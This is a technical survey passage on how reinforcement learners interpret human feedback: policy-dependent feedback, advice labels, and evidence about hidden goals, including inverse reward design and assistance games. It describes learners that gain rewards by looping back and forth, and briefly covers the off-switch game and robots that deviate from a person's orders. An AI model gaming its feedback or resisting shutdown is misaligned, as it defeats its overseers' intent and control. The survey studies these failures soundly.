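Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which θ must move to make action a more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for common actions getting more updates than rare ones.

The path shows what this does on average. Let a single number θ control the dog's choice on tile 2, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A signal f₁ for stepping forward changes θ by α(1 − p)f₁, and a signal f₂ for stepping back changes it by −αpf₂. Weighting these by how often the dog makes each choice gives an average change of

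αp(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂)

Only the difference between the two signals matters. The owner's signals of +1 and −0.5 differ by 1.5, so the dog drifts toward the door. The dog would drift at the same average speed if the owner added 10 to both.

The convergence condition is the general version of this. COACH improves the policy until it reaches a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve) if the average signal for each action is

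E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where Q is the action value under the learner's current policy and v can be anything that doesn't depend on the action. Setting v to 0 gives feedback as a current action value, and setting it to V(s) gives feedback as an advantage. The trouble is that the trainer would have to know the learner's policy to give exactly these signals. In practice, the trainer watches what the learner does and guesses.

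Live trainers give feedback after a delay, so the version of COACH for robots matches each signal to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. The old record shrinks by a factor λ at each step, and each signal applies to every action still in it. A long trace lets a trainer reward a whole sequence of actions with one signal.

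But long traces can bring the old problem back. Shah and colleagues analyze a variant, E-COACH, whose trace never fades within an episode, so each signal also counts toward all the actions before it. They show that E-COACH moves toward the policy with the highest discounted sum of signals. If the owner's signals are +1, +1 and −0.5 and γ is 0.9, that policy is to go back and forth outside the house. True advantages don't cause this problem, because the advantages of the learner's future actions average 0 under its current policy, so adding them up gives no reason to put off going indoors.

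### Five behaviors on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The +1 and −1 signals had a short trace. The +4 signal had a λ of 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% of the full credit.

The robot learned five behaviors involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

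- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- turning away from the ball when it was far and backing off when it was near;
- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- driving to the cylinder.

Each behavior took less than two minutes to train, including time to check that it worked. For the last behavior, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and reinforced the whole trip with a single +4.

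TAMER learned the first three behaviors but not the last two, and it tended to forget old behaviors while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the regression and designed a test to show this. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

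For example, suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A reward of 1 is evidence that 5 was too high, so the prediction for staying falls, and if it falls below 3, the robot moves. The mild praise has acted as a punishment because it was lower than predicted. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely. This difference matters if people praise a learner less as it improves, because a TAMER agent may lose a skill once its trainer starts to take it for granted.

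The comparison was hardly neutral, because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used fading praise and the other strategies that COACH was designed to handle. MacGlashan and colleagues call the robot results qualitative. The unlearning test is more convincing than the success counts, since TAMER's failure follows from its update rule and doesn't depend on who the trainer is.

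### Which learner wins under which feedback

Simulated trainers allow a fairer comparison because the researcher decides exactly what the signals mean. MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER, COACH and Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns action values from reward) in a small grid, running each combination 99 times. Shah and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on a 10-by-10 grid, with E-COACH in place of COACH and ten runs of each.

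| What the simulated trainer reports | MacGlashan and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Q-learning does best; TAMER can fail; COACH needs a long trace | E-COACH and Q-learning succeed; TAMER does poorly |
| Whether the action was right | TAMER does slightly better than COACH; Q-learning falls into positive reward cycles | All three succeed |
| The action's advantage | COACH does best; 29% of TAMER runs and 14% of Q-learning runs never succeed | E-COACH and Q-learning succeed; TAMER has difficulty |

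In the first study, each algorithm performs best with the kind of feedback it was built for. This is reassuring about the theory, but it doesn't show designers which kind a real person will give. The TAMER in that simulation was also simplified. The update rule in the paper adds each signal to a running total, while the TAMER in the unlearning test fits its predictions to the signals. The simplified version's 29% failure rate may therefore not apply to the full algorithm.

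The two studies disagree about whether Q-learning can safely add up right-or-wrong feedback, probably because they differ on what happens at the goal. Shah and colleagues argue that it can, but they assume that the labels keep coming. In the other study's simulation, the praise stopped when the learner reached the goal.

Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH weights early and late updates in an episode equally, as if the discount factor γ were 1, so it can settle on a worse policy when the task discounts later rewards. In their example, going left is worth about 14 and going right about 10 if later rewards count fully, but going right is better when γ is below 0.6. COACH goes left in both cases, and E-COACH corrects the weighting.

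The evidence from live trainers is more limited. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave COACH a neural network and compared the result, Deep COACH, with Deep TAMER in the video game Minecraft. Both learned to walk to a gold block within a few episodes. Deep COACH was better at patrolling the edge of a room, where Deep TAMER kept stopping. Both sometimes forgot what they had learned, but Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates, while in some trials Deep TAMER never did. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. But the study ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second, and the trainers were two of the paper's authors. Arumugam and colleagues left a comparison with ordinary users for future work.

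More recent studies have used larger groups of trainers but haven't made that comparison. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, says the central theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition that human feedback isn't ordinary reward. Yet *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest studies with live trainers, went back to treating it as reward. Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithms rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer. The learner added their ratings to the task's own reward and maximized the total. It did about as well as an improved Deep TAMER at bowling, and better at finding treasure in a maze and at hide-and-seek.

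This doesn't show that the reward reading was right, because the GUIDE learner had the task's reward as well as the ratings, while Deep TAMER had only the ratings. The maze tasks also subtracted 1 point per step, and ratings ran from −1 to +1. If the two were added on those scales, no step before the goal could earn more than 0, so no loop could produce a net gain. The task's reward would then have removed the problem that makes human feedback dangerous to maximize.

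Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalyzed the same 50 people's ratings and found that nearly identical behavior often got very different scores at different times. They suspect that trainers reward exploring early and expect results later, though lapses of attention would produce much the same pattern. To reduce the effect of these shifts, they compare ratings only within a window of about five seconds, treat small differences as ties, and train a reward model on which piece of behavior scored higher. If a trainer's standards drift slowly, both ratings in a pair reflect nearly the same standard, so the drift has little effect on the comparison.

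The reward model then replaced the person and continued training the agent. For the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, comparisons gave better results than fitting the raw scores in all three games. For the full group, comparisons did slightly worse in the treasure hunt, presumably because some people's ratings were unreliable even over five seconds. Ji and Chen got the best results by letting all 50 people's models vote on each comparison.

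## Feedback as advice about which action is right

A trainer giving advice only has to label an action right or wrong, whereas reporting an action value or an advantage requires judging how much better one action is than another. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that learns from these labels. Earlier systems had turned "that's right" into a reward, and somebody had to find a reward size that worked for each task. Advise skips that step and uses the labels to compute how likely it is that the action was right.

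### From labels to a policy

Advise's model of the person has one parameter, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors occur in communicating it to the learner, such as pressing the wrong key.

Suppose that before any feedback an action is as likely to be right as wrong. A "right" label has probability C if the action is right and 1 − C if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each "right" label therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Opposite labels cancel, so all that matters is Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones:

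P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, each label changes the odds by a factor of 4. One "right" label gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94, and three give about 0.98. With C = 0.55, it would take 21 agreeing labels to reach the same confidence as those three. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 a "right" label counts against the action.

This formula lets several actions in a state be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one is, which makes every label informative about the other actions too. The policy from feedback, π_F, is then proportional to

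C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions in s)

If the owner on the two-tile path has said "right" once for stepping forward from tile 2 and "wrong" once for stepping back, the dog's confidence in stepping forward is 0.94. Under the first formula it would be 0.80, because the label for stepping back wouldn't count.

Advise works alongside a learner that gets ordinary reward from its environment, such as points in a game. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action value instead of a single estimate. Drawing many samples from these distributions, and counting how often each action comes out best, gives a second policy, π_R. Advise multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

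π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) × π_F(a | s)

Suppose the dog's experience puts the probability that forward is best at 0.3. One "right" label with C = 0.8 raises it to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63, where 0.24 is 0.3 × 0.8 for forward and 0.14 is 0.7 × 0.2 for back. Three such labels raise it to 0.96. But if long experience had already lowered the probability to 0.01, one label would raise it only to about 0.04, because each source's influence depends on its certainty.

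The labels aren't part of the reward, so the dog can't get another biscuit by stepping back and repeating a step. A second "right" for the same step only makes the dog more confident that the step is right.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the learner had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The learner gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for each step. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program used these answers to simulate a teacher, so the researchers could vary how often the teacher gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct.

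They compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into numbers. Reward shaping adds the numbers to the game's reward. Action Biasing leaves the reward unchanged but gives praised actions a bonus when the learner chooses an action. Control Sharing sometimes picks the action from the feedback alone. In the table, 0 means no better than Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher, and 1 means the maximum possible reward.

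| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
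| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise did best with a perfect teacher and, unlike the other methods, never did noticeably worse than having no teacher. It lost most clearly to Action Biasing in Pac-Man with the middling teacher, by 0.13 to 0.25. Griffith and colleagues think Action Biasing gives feedback too much influence, but that here the extra influence pushed the learner toward the goal and did no harm.

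Reward shaping also suffered from the positive reward cycle. In Frogger, any feedback reward above 1 could make the learner loop endlessly, so the researchers had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighboring squares until the ghost drove it away.

The comparison favored Advise in one respect, because Advise was given the teacher's true consistency while the other methods kept settings tuned for the perfect teacher. Still, no single setting would have made Action Biasing work well with every teacher. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 beat the baseline with the middling teacher but did very badly with the 55% teacher. The right settings also depend on the size of the game. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, the three rival methods had almost no effect until they were retuned, while Advise still helped.

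### When the teacher's reliability is unknown

With real people, the designer has to guess C. When the true value was 0.8 and Advise was set to 0.55, it learned about as slowly as with no teacher. Setting C to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent stuck with a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare.

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) has the learner estimate each trainer's consistency, C, as it learns. It combines the game's reward with the labels to judge which actions are probably right, sets C to the share of labels that agree with this judgment, and repeats. With eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies ran from 0.2 to 0.9, every estimate settled near its true value. Once the learner knows that a trainer is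 always wrong, that trainer's labels are as useful as those of a trainer who is always right.

The game's reward helps the learner find out whether the owner is truthful or contrary. On tile 2, where there are only two moves, a contrary owner who wants the dog indoors gives the same labels as a truthful owner who wants it outside, so a learner with only those labels couldn't tell the two apart.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a way to save the trainers' time by asking only about the actions whose rightness is most uncertain. They tested it on simulated diabetes patients, with four simulated trainers of mixed quality. For the adult patient, blood sugar stayed in the target range 89% of the time during training, compared with 80% when the learner asked about random actions and 61% with no feedback. Choosing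 questions this way made little difference in a taxi game with many good routes, perhaps because uncertainty there often means several actions are fine.

### Twenty-six human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. Each watched videos of Pac-Man games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They all judged the same moves. The researchers then trained learners on each person's labels, with C set to 0.7, and averaged the score over 1,000 games.

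They had expected people to do worse than a simulated teacher. People did better, by 462 to 444 on one board and 413 to 372 on the other. Learners with no teacher scored 426 and 354. The simulated teacher knew one way of always winning and called every departure from it wrong, including moves that would also have won. People accepted several good strategies. So the volunteers beat a rather narrow-minded program, and a simulated teacher that recognized every winning move might have beaten them. It is still good evidence that ordinary people's labels can help a learner that reads them as advice. (The reported margins of error treat 30 training runs per person as separate samples, so they probably understate how much teachers differ.)

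On average, the volunteers left 30% of the moves unlabeled. Advise ignores the missing labels, but a teacher may mean something by not giving one.

Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what silence meant. After the first round, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval and the other half that it would treat silence as criticism. Everyone then labeled mirror images of the same videos. Labels from the approval group were less useful than before, with scores of 447 and 371, about the same as the simulated teacher's. Labels from the criticism group led to scores of 459 and 410, close to the original results.

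The researchers also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as "right" improved performance, even with labels from people who had just heard that silence would mean criticism. This may have more to do with the videos than with the people. The games in the videos were much better than random play, and labeling every move in them "right" worked better than labeling every move "wrong", so a learner that counts silence as approval is partly copying decent play.

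### Learning a trainer's habits

Many dog trainers give treats for good behavior and rarely punish, so a missing treat suggests that the dog made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence suggests that the dog did the right thing. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) model these habits in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, then gives no feedback with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right and μ₋ if it seemed wrong.

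| Signal | Probability if the action is right | Probability if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

In the reward and punishment rows, the habit appears equally in both columns and cancels out of Bayes' rule, so among trainers with the same error rate, only the meaning of silence varies. Suppose ε = 0.05 and an action is initially as likely to be right as wrong. If the trainer usually rewards but seldom punishes (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), silence lowers the probability that the action was right to 14%. If the trainer usually punishes but seldom rewards (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), silence raises it to 86%. If the trainer withholds rewards and punishments equally often, it stays at 50%.

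SABL needs the values of μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. A second version, I-SABL (the I is for "inferring"), works them out during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the learner can check how often the trainer kept quiet after right and wrong actions there. I-SABL starts with a guess at the target policy, weighs every possible pair of habits by how well it explains the history, and revises the policy to fit. It repeats this until the policy stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

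α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The first term is Advise's Δ multiplied by a weight. The sign of β depends on whether this trainer seems to give no feedback after right actions or after wrong ones.

Loftin and colleagues recruited students and amateur dog trainers online to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Rats appeared at 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to run toward each one. SABL learned the complete policy in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as numeric reward, one modeled on TAMER and the other on Cobot, did so in 17% and 19%. In a second study, with dog trainers only, I-SABL reached 50% and SABL 23%.

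A better interpretation of silence can't explain the gap in the first study, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer there and so ignored silence, as did the TAMER-like learner. Avoiding positive reward cycles can't explain it either, because the dog's move didn't affect which rat came next. SABL also used only the last signal after each move, so a trainer could correct a slip, while the numeric learners added up every key press. The second study is better evidence that silence is worth interpreting.

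An experiment with a simulated trainer showed how much misinterpreting feedback slows learning. The learner had to identify the target policy from 192 possibilities on a 15-by-15 grid, and the table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assumes balanced | SABL, assumes mostly rewards | SABL, assumes mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
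| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring the trainer's silence slowed learning, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning altogether. I-SABL always performed nearly as well as a learner that knew the trainer's habits from the start.

Who the trainers are also matters. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) found that volunteers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, gave balanced feedback in 93 and mostly punished in six. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who weren't chosen for experience with dogs, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced. Replacing the dog they trained with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. A fixed rule that silence means disapproval would therefore suit one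 group of trainers much better than the other.

Some trainers changed their habits partway through. One began by rewarding every correct move and later rewarded only at random, so silence after a correct move became normal. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, so it would need an extension to adapt to such changes.

### Whether counted labels are just values

A NeurIPS reviewer of the Advise paper objected that counting labels still converts them to values. Griffith and colleagues replied that they use Δ only to estimate how likely an action is to be right, and never combine it with the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm.

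The algebra gives the reviewer half the point. If only one action is right, the policy from feedback simplifies to

π_F(a | s) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s, a)

For any C above 0.5, the action with the highest Δ is also the most probable one. A learner that added up +1 for each "right" and −1 for each "wrong", without looking ahead, would rank the actions in the same order. If feedback were the only signal, both learners would choose the same action whenever they picked their top-ranked one.

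The two methods differ when the learner has something else to weigh the labels against. A total of +3 gives it no way to decide whether the labels should override a difference of 50 points in Pac-Man. With C = 0.8, the same three labels multiply the odds that the action is right by 64, and the learner can combine that with the odds from its own experience. So the benefit of Advise over a short-sighted value learner is a principled measure of certainty. Compared with a learner that adds labels to its reward, Advise also avoids cycles.

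### The teacher's judgment as a ceiling

That measure of certainty assumes that the errors are independent, like slips of the finger. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a teacher who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If an owner believes that the long way round is the quickest way in, three labels will make the dog 98% sure of it, and more labels will make it surer still, even though each one only repeats the same mistake. Environmental reward can eventually correct the mistake if the dog explores enough, but a dog that learns only from the labels can at best learn what its owner believes.

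Deliberate changes of standard cause similar trouble. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how Advise would handle the way animal trainers reward rough approximations at first and later withdraw the reward. Advise would treat the later labels as contradicting the earlier ones. After ten "right" labels for an early approximation, it would take ten "wrong" ones to return to even odds. Griffith and colleagues answered that feedback guides exploration while the learner finds out from reward what works. That is reasonable for Pac-Man, where the game's score provides a reward, but it doesn't help when the labels are the only signal.

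Deep TAMER's bowling suggests that a learner is limited by what its teacher can judge, which may be more than the teacher can do. But Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, note that evaluative feedback only responds to what the learner tries. A learner told that an action is wrong doesn't find out which action is right, so it has to keep trying until it happens on one the teacher approves of. A teacher's expertise can also be narrow. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), specialized trainers who performed well themselves knew little about situations off their usual path, where beginners keep ending up.

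### One situation at a time

Unlike TAMER, Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state, so the dog learns nothing about tile 1 from a hundred labels on tile 2. In the larger Frogger, the simulated teacher had answers for all 33,360 states, but no person would label that many.

With camera images the counts hardly work, because the learner may never see exactly the same picture twice. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) dropped the counts for a game modeled on Minecraft. Their learner asks a simulated teacher which actions are good in the current view. It then follows either the advice or its own neural network, depending on how large the network's errors are and how often the two have agreed.

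More recent work keeps the idea of multiplying policies but stores the result in a network. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) interprets a correction as a set of acceptable actions. The learner samples actions from its current policy, scores each by how well it fits that set, and combines the scores with the policy's probabilities. It then trains the network toward the combined distribution. Because a network can apply what it learns to similar situations, learning about one state at a time is a limit of the original algorithm, not of treating feedback as advice.

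SABL avoided the limit differently on its 15-by-15 grid, by choosing among 192 candidate policies, each the best route to some goal, with or without certain obstacles to avoid. A label on one square therefore counted for or against entire routes, including moves on squares the learner had never visited. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL needed about 39 explicit signals to find the right policy for all 225 squares, because it was in effect inferring the goal.

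## Feedback as evidence about a hidden goal

I-SABL inferred a goal only indirectly, by choosing among routes. Under the evidence reading, the learner instead keeps a probability for each goal the person might have, updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule after every signal, and acts on its current estimates.

I-SABL's model of the trainer covers reward, punishment and silence. People also give feedback by comparing two options, pushing a robot's arm aside or hitting its off switch, and inventing a new human model for each would be tedious. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one formula for all these kinds of feedback.

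### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues assume that a person who gives a signal is choosing it from a set of options, and that each option stands for some behavior by the robot. If g is the hidden goal, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | g) = exp(β × r(c, g)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′, g)), summed over all the options c′

Here r(c, g) is the total reward, under goal g, of the behavior that option c stands for. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best option. Psychologists and economists have long used this formula to model people's choices, and AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. The formula follows from assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average and are otherwise as unpredictable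 as possible.

Suppose the owner on the two-tile path sees two walks that start on tile 2, one straight into the house and one that goes back to tile 1 first, and picks the better one. If the owner's goal is "reach the house", the walks are worth 1 and 0.81, so the owner picks the direct one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.19β))

which is 55% at β = 1 and 87% at β = 10. If the goal is only "stay on the path", the walks are equally good and the owner picks either with probability 50%. A dog that starts out undecided between the two goals, and assumes β = 10, should raise its belief in "reach the house" to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.5), or about 64%, when the owner picks the direct walk. Even a perfectly reliable owner couldn't raise it above 67% with this one answer, because an indifferent owner would have given the same answer half the time.

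Biscuits and scoldings can tell the dog more. With the owner from the earlier example, who gives the fitting signal nine times in ten, a biscuit for stepping forward changed nothing, but one scolding for stepping back raised the dog's belief in "reach the house" from 50% to 90%. A second scolding for the same step would raise it to 99%. (In the formula, this owner has a β of about 2.2 if the fitting signal is worth 1 and the other one 0.)

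This dog has no reason to make the detour that tempted the dog in the reward reading. After one scolding, the "reach the house" goal contributes 0.9 × 1 to the expected value of going straight in, and only 0.9 × 0.81 to that of stepping back first. Stepping back would let the dog earn another biscuit on the way forward, but that biscuit adds nothing to the return and would only confirm something the dog already knows. (Whether a learner of this kind might still gain by influencing the signals is a separate question.)

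A learner that infers the goal can also do better than the advice it is given. If an owner wrongly believes that the long way round is the quickest way into the house, a dog that learns only from the owner's right-or-wrong labels will keep taking the long way. A dog that infers "reach the house" from the same labels can take the short way, provided its model of the owner allows for mistakes about routes. But it will sometimes do what its owner told it not to do. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that this is unavoidable, because a robot can improve on a person's performance only by deviating from the person's orders.

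### Comparisons, pushes and the off switch

To use the formula, a designer has to specify the options and the behavior each one stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call the option's grounding. Both are easy to specify for a comparison, because the options are the two behaviors the person saw and each stands for itself.

A correction is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup over a laptop and someone pushes it to one side. The options are all the pushes the person could have given, of any direction or size. Each push corresponds to the route the arm would take if its planned route bent smoothly through the point it was pushed to, with the start and end fixed. The robot can compare the route from the actual push with the routes other pushes would have produced, and infer that cups should stay away from laptops. A robot that merely gave way to the push would go over the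 laptop again next time. The push gives no information about where the cup should end up, because every bent route ends in the same place.

Someone who switches a robot off had only one alternative, which was to leave it alone. Pressing the button stands for everything the robot had done up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the rest of the robot's plan. So the press is evidence that standing still was better than whatever the robot was about to do. (The off-switch game uses the same choice to ask whether a robot would let a person press the button.)

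The grounding for reward and punishment brings back the slider experiment, in which people rated the same step differently after different histories. Jeon and colleagues let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person had expected it to do. Under the formula, the probability of praise is

P(+1 | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(actual, g) − r(expected, g)]))

which depends only on the difference between the two. That is close to an advantage, and it makes the same prediction about the side gate: praise for a dog that usually rambles, and a scolding for one that usually takes the door. But COACH uses the signal to push its policy up or down, while this learner uses it to find out about the goal. It also has to guess what the person expected, which it may never have observed.

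Language is also evidence about a hidden goal. A robot that stands still all day has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have asked for that, so a learner that considers what else the person could have said will look for a goal that involves moving.

Robots can also learn what people want from evidence other than feedback. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Rohin Shah (not the Shah who analyzed E-COACH) has a robot infer people's preferences from how they left their surroundings. An unbroken vase on a busy table, for example, suggests that people have been careful not to knock it over. The method is best at finding things the robot should leave alone, which people also tend to forget to mention. On its own, it produces a robot that prefers to keep everything as it is, so Shah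 combines it with other sources.

One formula makes such combinations simple. If the signals are independent once the goal is fixed, the learner multiplies their probabilities, whether they came from a push, a comparison or an off switch. The learner can also work out which kind of signal would be most informative. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, the learner did best by asking for demonstrations at the start, when it knew little, and for comparisons later. The person's choice of signal is also informative. If someone hits the off switch when they could have given a gentle push, that suggests a push wouldn't have been enough.

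All of this depends on the designer's guess about which options the person was choosing between. If someone switches off a robot vacuum cleaner because the phone is ringing, a robot that considers only "this plan" and "standing still" may conclude that the person dislikes clean floors. More generally, a designer who is free to choose both the options and the grounding can make almost any signal fit the formula, so the fit is not evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues offer a method for building human models, but each model still needs to be tested on people.

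### A written reward as evidence

Even a reward function that an engineer writes for a learner to maximize can be treated as evidence, though it is the clearest case of feedback as a reward. Engineers can check that a reward function leads to the right behavior in their training environments, but not in situations they haven't thought of. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written function as evidence about what the engineer wants.

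The options are all the reward functions the engineer might have written, and each stands for the behavior it produces in the training environments. The engineer is therefore likely to write a function that produces good behavior there, regardless of what it would produce elsewhere. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of goals the engineer might have had in mind.

Suppose an engineer trains a robot dog in a garden with a path and flowerbeds. The written reward is 1 for entering the house, −1 for stepping on a flowerbed and 0 for everything else. The dog then moves to a garden with a pond, where one step through the water takes it into the house and the dry route takes three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the wet route is worth 1 under the written reward and the dry route is worth 0.81, so an ordinary reinforcement learner takes the wet route.

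Inverse reward design takes into account that the training garden had no pond. An engineer who didn't care about ponds and an engineer who dreaded them would have been equally happy with the written function, because it produced the same behavior in training. The 0 for ponds is therefore no evidence either way, and the dog must rely on its earlier beliefs about ponds. If it gives a one-in-ten chance to a goal under which a swim costs 10, the wet route has an expected value of 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, and the dog walks round. It would take the wet route only if it thought that chance was below about 2%. The −1 for flowerbeds is evidence, because the training garden had flowerbeds and the number could affect what the dog did there.

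This is perhaps the most appealing use of the evidence reading, since the engineer doesn't have to do anything new. But the learner must already have some idea of how bad a pond might be. A dog with no such idea can't hedge, and a dog that is too pessimistic about the unknown would treat every unfamiliar paving stone as dangerous and never get home.

### The assistance game

A learner usually has to act before it is certain of the goal, and its actions affect what it finds out next. An assistance game puts the learning and the acting into one problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to two earlier proposals, "hidden-goal MDPs" from 2014 and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) from 2016. The game extends a Markov decision process to two players, a human and an assistant:

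- each player has its own set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do;
- at the start, chance picks a goal g from a known distribution, and only the human sees it;
- both players get the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; g), which depends on the state, the human's action, the assistant's action and the goal;
- both try to make the expected return as large as possible.

The human's policy can depend on g, but the assistant's can depend only on the history of states and actions, including the human's, and that history doesn't contain the reward. Giving the dog a biscuit is one of the owner's actions in this game, and it matters to the dog only as evidence about g. The dog has to learn about g to get a high return, but it has no reason to learn more than that requires.

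CIRL was a response to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person do a task and infers their reward function. A robot that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself, whereas the assistant in CIRL tries to get coffee for the human. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone making coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who slows down and shows it where the cups are. In CIRL, the human gains from teaching because the assistant will use what it learns. Hadfield-Menell shows that such teaching can be much more efficient than having the robot learn by imitation.

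If the designer fixes the human's policy, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem in which the learner can't see part of the state (here, the goal). Such problems are very hard to solve exactly, and until recently researchers had tried assistance games only on small grids with a few possible goals.

### Crust first, filling later

A more familiar design has two modules, one that learns what the person wants and one that acts on that estimate. Shah, Freire and colleagues call this design reward learning. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), they argue that a single policy that both learns and acts can do things the two modules can't.

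Shah explained the argument in 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie.

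To see what the plan gains, suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. Suppose also that the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each hour's delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right filling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake | 2 hours | 1/3 | 0.27 |
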